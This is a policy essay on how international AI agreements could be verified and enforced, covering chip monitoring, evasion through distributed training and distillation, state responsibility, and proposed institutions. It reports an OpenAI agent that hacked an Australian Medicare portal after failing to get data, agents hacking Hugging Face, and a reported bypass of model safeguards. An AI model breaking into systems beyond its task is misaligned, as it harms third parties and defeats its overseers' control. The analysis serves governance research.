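In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that states could eventually put all six in place, so that a cheater who defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

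Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US securities regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. An exile group exposed Iran's plant at Natanz, so human sources can matter even where inspectors have regular access. But a government might find a small team loyal enough to keep a secret, especially if AI systems did most of the work.

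Researchers have limited confidence in the methods for verifying an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart think states could likely verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to do so very soon, but only with strong political will and access to the sites. They also say most of their methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably evade the chip-based methods and monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature, though inspectors could begin physical visits today.

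These are mostly expert judgements, because no one has tried the methods on a government determined to cheat. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only in cooperative settings. No one has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart's doubts deserve particular weight. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has published a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, so they had little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

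### What a count of chips would miss

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. If the amount they need halves every year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 3 × 10²³ after five years. One hundred chips in a container could then do in three months the training that once took 10,000 chips one month. To keep covering equally capable models, governments would have to lower the computing limit every year and search for smaller and smaller facilities.

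Governments could try to restrict the research behind these improvements, but that research leaves few traces. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the techniques behind two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test them. It would also need skilled people, and Scher estimates that only tens of thousands worldwide can advance the frontier. Governments could watch or interview a group of that size, but that would become less useful as AI systems took over the research.

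A developer can also spread a training run across many sites. Ansari describes INTELLECT-1, a model that was trained on computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have used this method to train models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across several continents. Frontier models are much larger, and it isn't clear that the method can work for them. But a state that can't hide 10,000 chips in one building might be able to hide them by splitting them among a hundred containers.

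A developer could also get around the limit by secretly training a model above it, then using that model's outputs to train a smaller one below it. The smaller model could have much of the larger one's ability, and its own training records would look legal.

IAEA inspectors detect diverted uranium by finding less of it than the accounts record. This method would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run it, so controlling chips could limit how many copies operate at once. But nobody can recall weights once they have left the developer's control, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. An agreement restricting the release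 of dangerous models would therefore have to prevent breaches, because penalties could not undo them.

### How long will chips provide leverage?

Advanced chips could provide the kind of leverage that the Montreal Protocol got from trade and the Financial Action Task Force got from banking, and even fewer suppliers control them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the governments of these four places agreed, they could track new chips from the factory or halt their production.

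A chip ban would also act directly on what the agreement regulates, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. But it would take effect slowly because the 20.2 million chips already in use would keep working. A state that had stocked up could continue for years without new ones.

The leverage is also uneven. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari cites an assessment that these controls have mostly worked, although smugglers get around them through third countries. China therefore has less to lose from a breach, and a promise of more chips might influence it more than a threat to cut supplies. As with the veto, enforcement would be weakest against the state that holds most of the power. The United States would be the hardest country to punish because its companies design most of the leading AI chips, Taiwan depends on it for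 weapons, and South Korea depends on it for military protection.

Koopmanschap and Barten think chip production is unlikely to spread out in the next few years, and that no state could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. Ansari is more worried about time. He cites an estimate that chips able to measure and report their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. The total is five and a half to eight years, and chip production may stay concentrated for only that long.

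Both could be right, since TSMC might keep its position while more efficient training made older or smuggled chips good enough to train a dangerous model. Much also depends on how quickly China can build its own chip industry, which outsiders find hard to judge.

### When does a company's act count as a state's?

Treaties bind states, but companies develop most frontier models. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for a company's act in only a few situations, such as when the company uses official powers given to it by law, follows the state's instructions, or acts under the state's direction or control. A state can also become responsible by later adopting the act as its own. Licensing or even owning a company does not by itself make the state responsible for what the company does.

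The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has set a high standard for control. In the Nicaragua case, it refused to treat the Contras' abuses as American acts. The United States had financed, armed and trained the rebels, but the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By contrast, the Court held Iran responsible in 1980 for the continuing occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, because Iran's leaders had endorsed the militants' actions and kept the hostages there.

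An incident in June 2026 shows how these rules might apply to AI. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It read some of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking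 a government website.

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

There is no public evidence that the US government instructed the agent, controlled the test or approved of the result. The breach was therefore probably not an act of the United States under international law, even though an American company's system broke into a foreign government's server.

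The United States might still have a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable care to stop people in its territory from seriously harming other states. A state that takes such care meets the duty even if harm occurs. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ held Albania responsible for mine damage to two British warships because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning, although the court did not find that Albania had laid them. The duty can also cover harm caused by companies. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State, and ordered controls on the smelter.

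The Medicare breach would be a weak case, because it did little damage and the US government may not have known about the test. A later case could be stronger, because after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and the company disclosed the Medicare breach in September, a government could no longer easily claim that it did not foresee such accidents. But states disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule for cyber operations. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that states had not yet established such a rule. Australia thinks a state should take reasonable steps if it knows of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory and can stop it. Australia also could not readily take the dispute to the ICJ, because the United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

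The remaining option is Australian law, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that a government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime and whether existing law is adequate. Hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain access without permission, and a prosecutor might struggle to find one if OpenAI's staff had asked only for research. The government also plans to propose an AI safety law in 2027, but it can't send inspectors into OpenAI's offices in California without American consent.

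A treaty could close part of this gap by making states answer for their companies. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its country's activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. An AI treaty could also set a deadline for reporting incidents. Australia waited 83 days after the breach, including 29 after OpenAI had recorded it.

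### Eighteen days without two models

In the same month, the United States showed how much power a state has over a company in its territory. Biometric Update reports that a government directive ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was concerned about a reported way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

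No court, treaty body or foreign government had to agree to this. The US government has sometimes found it harder to control its own states. In Medellín's case, the president could not make Texas obey an ICJ judgment. An AI treaty that worked through national regulators could therefore be strict and fast if the governments concerned wanted to enforce it. The US and Chinese governments would have most of the power to do so.

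The directive also had clear limits as a model for enforcement. The United States was acting on its own security concerns, and it might be far less willing to shut down a leading American company because a rival had complained. Users abroad lost access without their governments having any say. According to Biometric Update, the episode raised questions about what evidence the government had and how anyone could review it. The order worked because Anthropic could still switch the models off. If it had published the weights, other people could have kept running them.

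### What can change in fifteen months

International bodies can take far longer to act. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not refer it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that, a year after the finding, 21 members voted only to demand cooperation, which left a referral for later. The referral needed a separate resolution, according to Arab News's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

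Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 13-fold in 15 months (2^(15/4) ≈ 13.45). The table applies the same rate to other delays.

| Delay | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| From the September 2001 attacks to resolution 1373 | 17 days | 1.1 times |
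| Snapback of UN sanctions after notice | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| From the Medicare breach to OpenAI's notice | 83 days | 1.6 times |
| From the IAEA Board's 2005 finding on Iran to its referral | Just over 4 months | 2 times |
| From adoption to legal force of the Montreal Protocol's 1990 adjustment | Just over 8 months | 4 times |
| From the IAEA Board's 2025 finding on Iran to its referral | 15 months | 13 times |

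A system that can do tasks 13 times as long is not necessarily 13 times as dangerous, and the trend may slow. The comparison with the IAEA is also a little unfair, because the Board was using the delay to bargain with Iran and had acted much faster in 2005 and 2006. Still, if an agreement relied on this kind of bargaining, the response to a model could come after its developer had replaced it.

Nuclear agreements can more easily give other countries time to respond to a violation than AI agreements can. The 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, and inspectors could estimate that time from its uranium stock and centrifuges. Nobody can calculate with similar confidence how long a developer needs to reach a particular AI capability.

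### When cheating could win for good

The repeated game described earlier is based on the assumption that a cheater's advantage ends once the other side responds. In that game, each side gets 3 a year if both comply and 1 if both cheat, while a side that cheats alone gets 5. If d, the weight on next year, is 0.9, compliance is worth 30 in total and cheating is worth 14.

With AI, a state might hope to build a system so capable that others could no longer punish it. Let q be the probability that cheating wins such a lead. Suppose the cheater gets 5 in the first year and, if it succeeds, another 5 in every later year. Success is then worth 50, so cheating is worth 50q + 14(1 − q) on average. Compliance pays only if

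30 ≥ 14 + 36q, which means that q must be below about 0.44.

If the lead is worth 10 a year after the first, success is worth 95 and q must be below about 0.20. These values are illustrative because no one knows what such a lead would be worth or how likely it is. The calculation leaves out the fear that a rival will cheat first, which would make compliance less attractive.

Patience deters cheating much less than it did in the basic game, because a patient government also cares more about keeping the lead. If q is above about 0.22, a government will cheat for a lead worth 10 a year, however much it values the future.

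The result changes if the cheater expects disaster. Suppose that rushing to build the system would cause an accident that left the cheater with 0 in every later year. Cheating would then be worth 5 if the project succeeded and 14 if it failed, both less than the 30 from compliance. Now suppose that a government sees a 40% chance of building the system. If it is certain that the system would bring a lead worth 10 a year, it will cheat. If it thinks that disaster is as likely as the lead, cheating is worth 28.4, still less than the 30 from compliance, and it will comply. Evidence of danger that rival governments both believe could therefore make an agreement easier to keep. According to Biometric Update, the UN's scientific panel called the Hugging Face attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI.

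Fast detection matters more here than in the basic game because it gives a cheater less time to win a lead. Suppose each year of hidden work brings a 12% chance of a lead worth 10 a year. A government that expects to be caught after one year will comply, because cheating is worth about 24, which is less than complying is worth. If it expects to stay hidden for two years, cheating is worth about 34, which is more than complying is worth, so it will cheat. In the basic game, the same government would comply even if it could hide its cheating for six years.

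## How would the proposed AI institutions enforce their rules?

Most proposed AI institutions would leave punishment to states, and none would have a dependable way to act against the United States or China over that government's objection. They could do more against companies and smaller states, because governments could cut off their access to markets and chips. Other proposals would build limits into chips or AI systems so that fewer breaches need punishing, or would rely on the great powers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

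### An agency modelled on the IAEA

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The agency would inspect the largest AI projects, test them against safety standards and restrict how companies used the results.

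An AI institution that copied the IAEA's structure would have a board of member states, which would judge inspectors' findings by majority vote and refer serious breaches to the UN Security Council. Any permanent member could veto a response, so the outcome would depend on whether the permanent members agreed, as it did in the two referrals of Iran. The two states best placed to break the rules on AI are permanent members, so each could veto a response to its own breach.

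*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that the IAEA was easier to run because the permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons, whereas their interests in AI regulation diverge. Governments might also use inspections to learn foreign companies' secrets, as some scholars believe happened at the IAEA.

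An agency that could only inspect and report would still expose cheating sooner. Governments that wanted to impose their own sanctions could cite its findings instead of asking others to trust their intelligence services.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues would rely on national trade law instead of the Security Council to enforce their rules. They propose an International AI Organization, modeled on air safety regulation, that would certify countries rather than companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each government oversees its airlines, and the American regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that oversight falls short.

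Under the plan, each government would license AI companies, large training runs (perhaps those above 10²⁴ operations) and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation's auditors would check whether each government enforced those licences. A government that did not would lose its certificate. Other members would then refuse to import products that relied on that country's AI, and they could stop selling it chips.

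The plan includes an optional answer to the sanctioners' dilemma, which is to require each state to write these trade limits into its own law to keep its certificate. Members normally have to organise to impose a penalty, but under this rule it would apply unless they organised to prevent it.

Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version could unravel if a key market left. Suppose that meeting the standards costs each country 4.5, and that a member gains 1 for every 10% of the world market that other members hold. If a country with 40% of the market leaves, a country with 20% gains only 4 from staying, so it leaves too. Membership was still worth 5 to a country with 10% after the first departure, but it is worth only 3 after the second, so that country also leaves. If a country with 10% had left first instead, the one with 20% would still gain 7 and would stay. The system could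 therefore probably survive losing a small member but not the United States.

The trade limits would also be hard to apply to software. Customs officers can hold a shipment of chips, but they can't tell whether a foreign car company used an uncertified model to design its engines. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to deal with this. The limits would probably work best on chips and on AI services that companies sell openly.

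The plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could escape it by taking over a project for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues reply that companies do most frontier development, and that civilian rules could serve as a trial for military ones. Starting with civilian AI was reasonable in 2023, but the exemption would matter more as governments took a closer interest in the most capable models.

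Poorer countries could lose access to foreign markets because they can't afford a competent AI regulator, much as some struggle to get off the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. To prevent this, the organisation would monitor companies for any government that asked, and leave the penalties to that government. Outside monitoring might also be more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's work to lift inspection, since people would have less faith in a lift if the sign said the building's owner had inspected it. The service would reduce the cost of complying, but it would not give poorer countries more say over the standards. Trager and colleagues suggest doing that through a board with seats for states that have no frontier companies.

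### The EU's power over its market

The EU already uses access to its market in this way, although it regulates companies directly. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It can also test the model and ask for its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the company to fix the problem or take the model off the market.

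The Commission can impose fines without asking the member states. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access to a model. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts, but no foreign government can veto them.

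The European Commission says it will begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough. If a company offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding, which might settle a case faster than a fine would. But Christoph warns that the AI Office has too few staff for its task. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

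A contested case could take years, judging by the Commission's record with social media. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. At the doubling rate used earlier, the length of task that AI can complete would grow 64-fold in that time. Later in December 2025, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner closely associated with the act, from entering the country. The Commission still opened another investigation into X the next month, over sexual images linked to the company's AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

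The EU's leverage is weakest over AI that a company doesn't sell in Europe. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI system, and a company could use such a system for research without releasing it. The AI Act also exempts systems sold only for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found similar exemptions in other countries' laws.

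### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Governments would halt progress towards superintelligence, in both military and civilian projects, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. A technical body under the Council would track chips, monitor their use and propose changes to the rules.

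Members would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence and whistleblowers. They would then move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

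At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. After five years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about a week. The draft therefore also bans research that would make frontier AI more efficient. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

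The proposed deadlines are much shorter than in most treaties. A government accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council ordered an inspection, the government would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the government give up hardware or call for sanctions.

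States that did not join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Given credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, members could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. An attacking state would have to explain publicly what it was doing and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

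The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The drafters modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of its executive council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this veto by having each power run its own verification and receive everything the technical body learns. Any member could also take Protective Actions without the Council's permission. If either great power cheated, the other would therefore have to rely mainly on its intelligence services and threats.

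The legal case for using force this way is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, but training a dangerous model falls well short of one. Members could agree not to retaliate against one another, but they could not give up the Charter's protection on behalf of a state that never joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that governments will do what they think their security requires anyway, and that agreeing on conditions in advance may prevent abuse. The threat of force might deter a small state, but a government that bombed a data centre in China or the United States would risk nuclear war.

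An institution that can inspect any data centre and keep track of researchers could help a government control its own people. Scher and colleagues concede this, but answer that superintelligence could give even more power to whoever built it first, perhaps as few as one to ten people. They add that limiting the institution's powers, sharing control of it and making it transparent would reduce the danger. Their comparison is a good reason to accept the surveillance only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

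Smaller states would have little influence. The Council could amend the treaty by itself, so the United States and China could change other members' obligations without their consent. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and give up or destroy its large chip clusters during that year. In return, the Council's members would pay the regular budget, and other countries could keep using existing AI. The Council could also admit more members, but many governments would still hesitate to let two rivals rewrite their obligations.

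Scher and colleagues acknowledge that political support for the agreement does not yet exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

### Chips that refuse

Another way to avoid a deadlocked council is to build enforcement into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof case. The second processor could show inspectors that the chip had stayed within a training limit without revealing the owner's model or data. It could also stop the chip from doing forbidden work. For example, two governments could agree that no training run may pass 10²⁵ operations without a licence from both. The chips used for a run would count their combined operations and stop at the limit unless both governments had licensed the run.

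According to the proposal itself, early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. A state that owned the chips would have years to take them apart in private, and a single success would give it a method it could use on the rest. Chips already in use also lack the feature. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that rival governments would have to be able to trust the hardware, which is partly a political problem.

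Whoever could change the rules on the chips would have great power over the countries that used them. A hostile government might be able to shut down another country's data centres, including those that run its hospitals and banks. The designers could reduce that risk by requiring several governments to approve any change. No government could then remove a rule alone, but any of them could block a new one, so the arrangement suits a permanent limit better than one that has to become stricter every year.

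### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies a similar idea to the AI agents that governments use. The agent would obey its government unless an order would break a particular treaty. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids and an officer ordered one, the agent would refuse. The article calls this commitment "self-executing" because it would not depend on another state to punish a breach. The proposal resembles Koh's account of how law restrains governments from within, except that software would take the place of judges and officials.

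The agent would need to interpret the treaty. The article suggests training agents to apply the Vienna Convention's rules, or creating a tribunal to settle difficult questions. But as the training dummies example showed, those rules can allow more than one plausible reading, and a government could train its agents to choose the one that suits it. It could also give the job to another AI system or to a person. To rule that out, other states would need to know which systems its armed forces were using, which governments are especially reluctant to reveal.

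Developers also can't yet guarantee that agents will stay within their limits. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The article treats the technology as promising but unproven, and covers only agents that states deploy. Treaty-following AI seems more likely to help a government that wants to keep its promises than to restrain one that doesn't. For instance, it could prevent an officer acting without authority from breaching a treaty.

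### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers already have a way to restrain one another. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if necessary, attack the data centre itself. Each state would act for itself, so no council could delay the response.

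The repeated game shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. A government that valued a permanent lead at 10 a year would comply only if its chance of winning that lead was below about 20%. Suppose its secret project would have a 50% chance of succeeding without interference. Its rivals would then need slightly more than a 60% chance of finding and stopping the project in time, and the government would have to believe that they would try.

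Both conditions are open to doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that technology alone can't solve the problems of watching rival projects and deciding what should trigger an attack. A government that guessed wrong might attack a harmless project. Governments that feared an attack might also hide their chips or spread them out. Even successful sabotage may bring only a short delay. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed, and a developer with a backup copy of its model could resume training elsewhere.

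Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons yet, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States might well hold back again now that China has hundreds of nuclear weapons.

They reply that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects whether or not anyone plans for it, so it is better to reduce the risks in advance. They suggest that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says such a standoff may be the default. This is a fair argument for preparation, but deterrence would still require verification, because letting rivals see inside data centres would take inspections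 or something like them.

Few smaller states could protect themselves by sabotaging an American or Chinese project, so most would depend on one great power to stop the other. Either power might also sabotage a smaller state's project for commercial reasons while claiming that the project was dangerous.

### Who could block each response?

| Design | Whom it binds | Who detects a breach | Who decides | Who acts | Who could block action |
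|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | Member states | Inspectors | A board, by majority, then the Security Council | UN members, on the Council's orders | Any permanent member of the Council |
| Certification of countries | Certified states, which regulate their companies | Auditors and national regulators | The new organisation | Member states, through trade law | A large market that leaves or won't apply the limits |
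| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | The AI Office | The European Commission | The European Commission | The EU's courts |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Members, though it also targets outsiders | Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence services | The US and China, by consensus | Members, together or alone | The US or China, but only for joint action |
| Chips with built-in limits | Owners of the new chips | The chips | Governments that set the rules | The chips | An owner who defeats the hardware or uses older chips |
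| Treaty-following AI | States that deploy the agents | The agents | The agents or a tribunal | The agents, by refusing orders | A government that uses another system |
| Threatened sabotage | Nobody, legally | Rival intelligence services | Each rival for itself | Each rival for itself | Nobody, though fear of retaliation could |

Of the enforcers in the table, only the EU can already detect, judge and punish a breach without another government's help, but it can do this only to companies that want customers in the EU. The other proposals could borrow several features that have made enforcement easier to start or harder to stop.

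With automatic penalties, states don't have to assemble a majority after every breach. Snapback worked this way for UN sanctions on Iran, and certification would do the same for trade limits. But the evidence may be wrong. If monitoring software wrongly flagged 5% of honest data centres, a yearly check of 1,000 of them would produce 50 false alarms. The first automatic penalty should therefore be easy to reverse, such as a pause in chip deliveries. The accused state should get a hearing within days, and harsher measures could wait for a decision.

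Majority voting would prevent any one state from blocking action against itself, but the great powers might refuse to join an institution that could outvote them. Letting them vote on whether to stop an action, instead of whether to begin it, may be a better compromise. The treaty against superintelligence could let an inspection go ahead unless both the United States and China voted to cancel it. Both countries have already accepted a similar rule, though an untested one, in the Chemical Weapons Convention. They might be much less willing to accept it for data centres that hold their most valuable models.

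Monitoring bodies should not need a new vote to keep operating. Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea by vetoing its renewal, but it could not end IAEA inspections in Iran this way because they rest on a permanent agreement. Members can still obstruct a permanent body by withholding its funding. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body is permanent, but either Council member could refuse to approve its budget. Funding from a fee on every new AI chip would be harder to withhold.

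The draft also lets the technical body's director tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Keeping the change in force until both voted to remove it would prevent either country from ending it alone, but it would also let one official impose costly restrictions for as long as either government wanted them.

A benefit gives an institution leverage only if the institution can take it back. A country that rents computing power or uses a model over the internet can lose access the same day, but a country that has a copy of the model's weights can keep using them. Chip deliveries fall in between, because an institution can stop the next shipment but not recall the last one. Recipients, in turn, worry that richer states will stop sharing once they have what they want. *Treaty-Following AI* counts this among the main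 obstacles to an AI agreement. A prepaid fund run jointly by donors and recipients would give both sides some protection.

A small founding group could act sooner than a universal organisation, but it would need to include both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The group would also need the governments that control the chip supply, including Taiwan's. China would not accept Taiwan as a state party to a treaty, so the draft suggests following the example of nuclear safeguards, where Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

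Like the Montreal Protocol, an AI agreement could be written to take effect only after enough countries had ratified it. The threshold would be their combined share of computing power. Other states could join later to get chips and market access. Because the founders would already have written the rules, these states would have good reason to demand seats on the board and a share of the benefits before accepting inspections.
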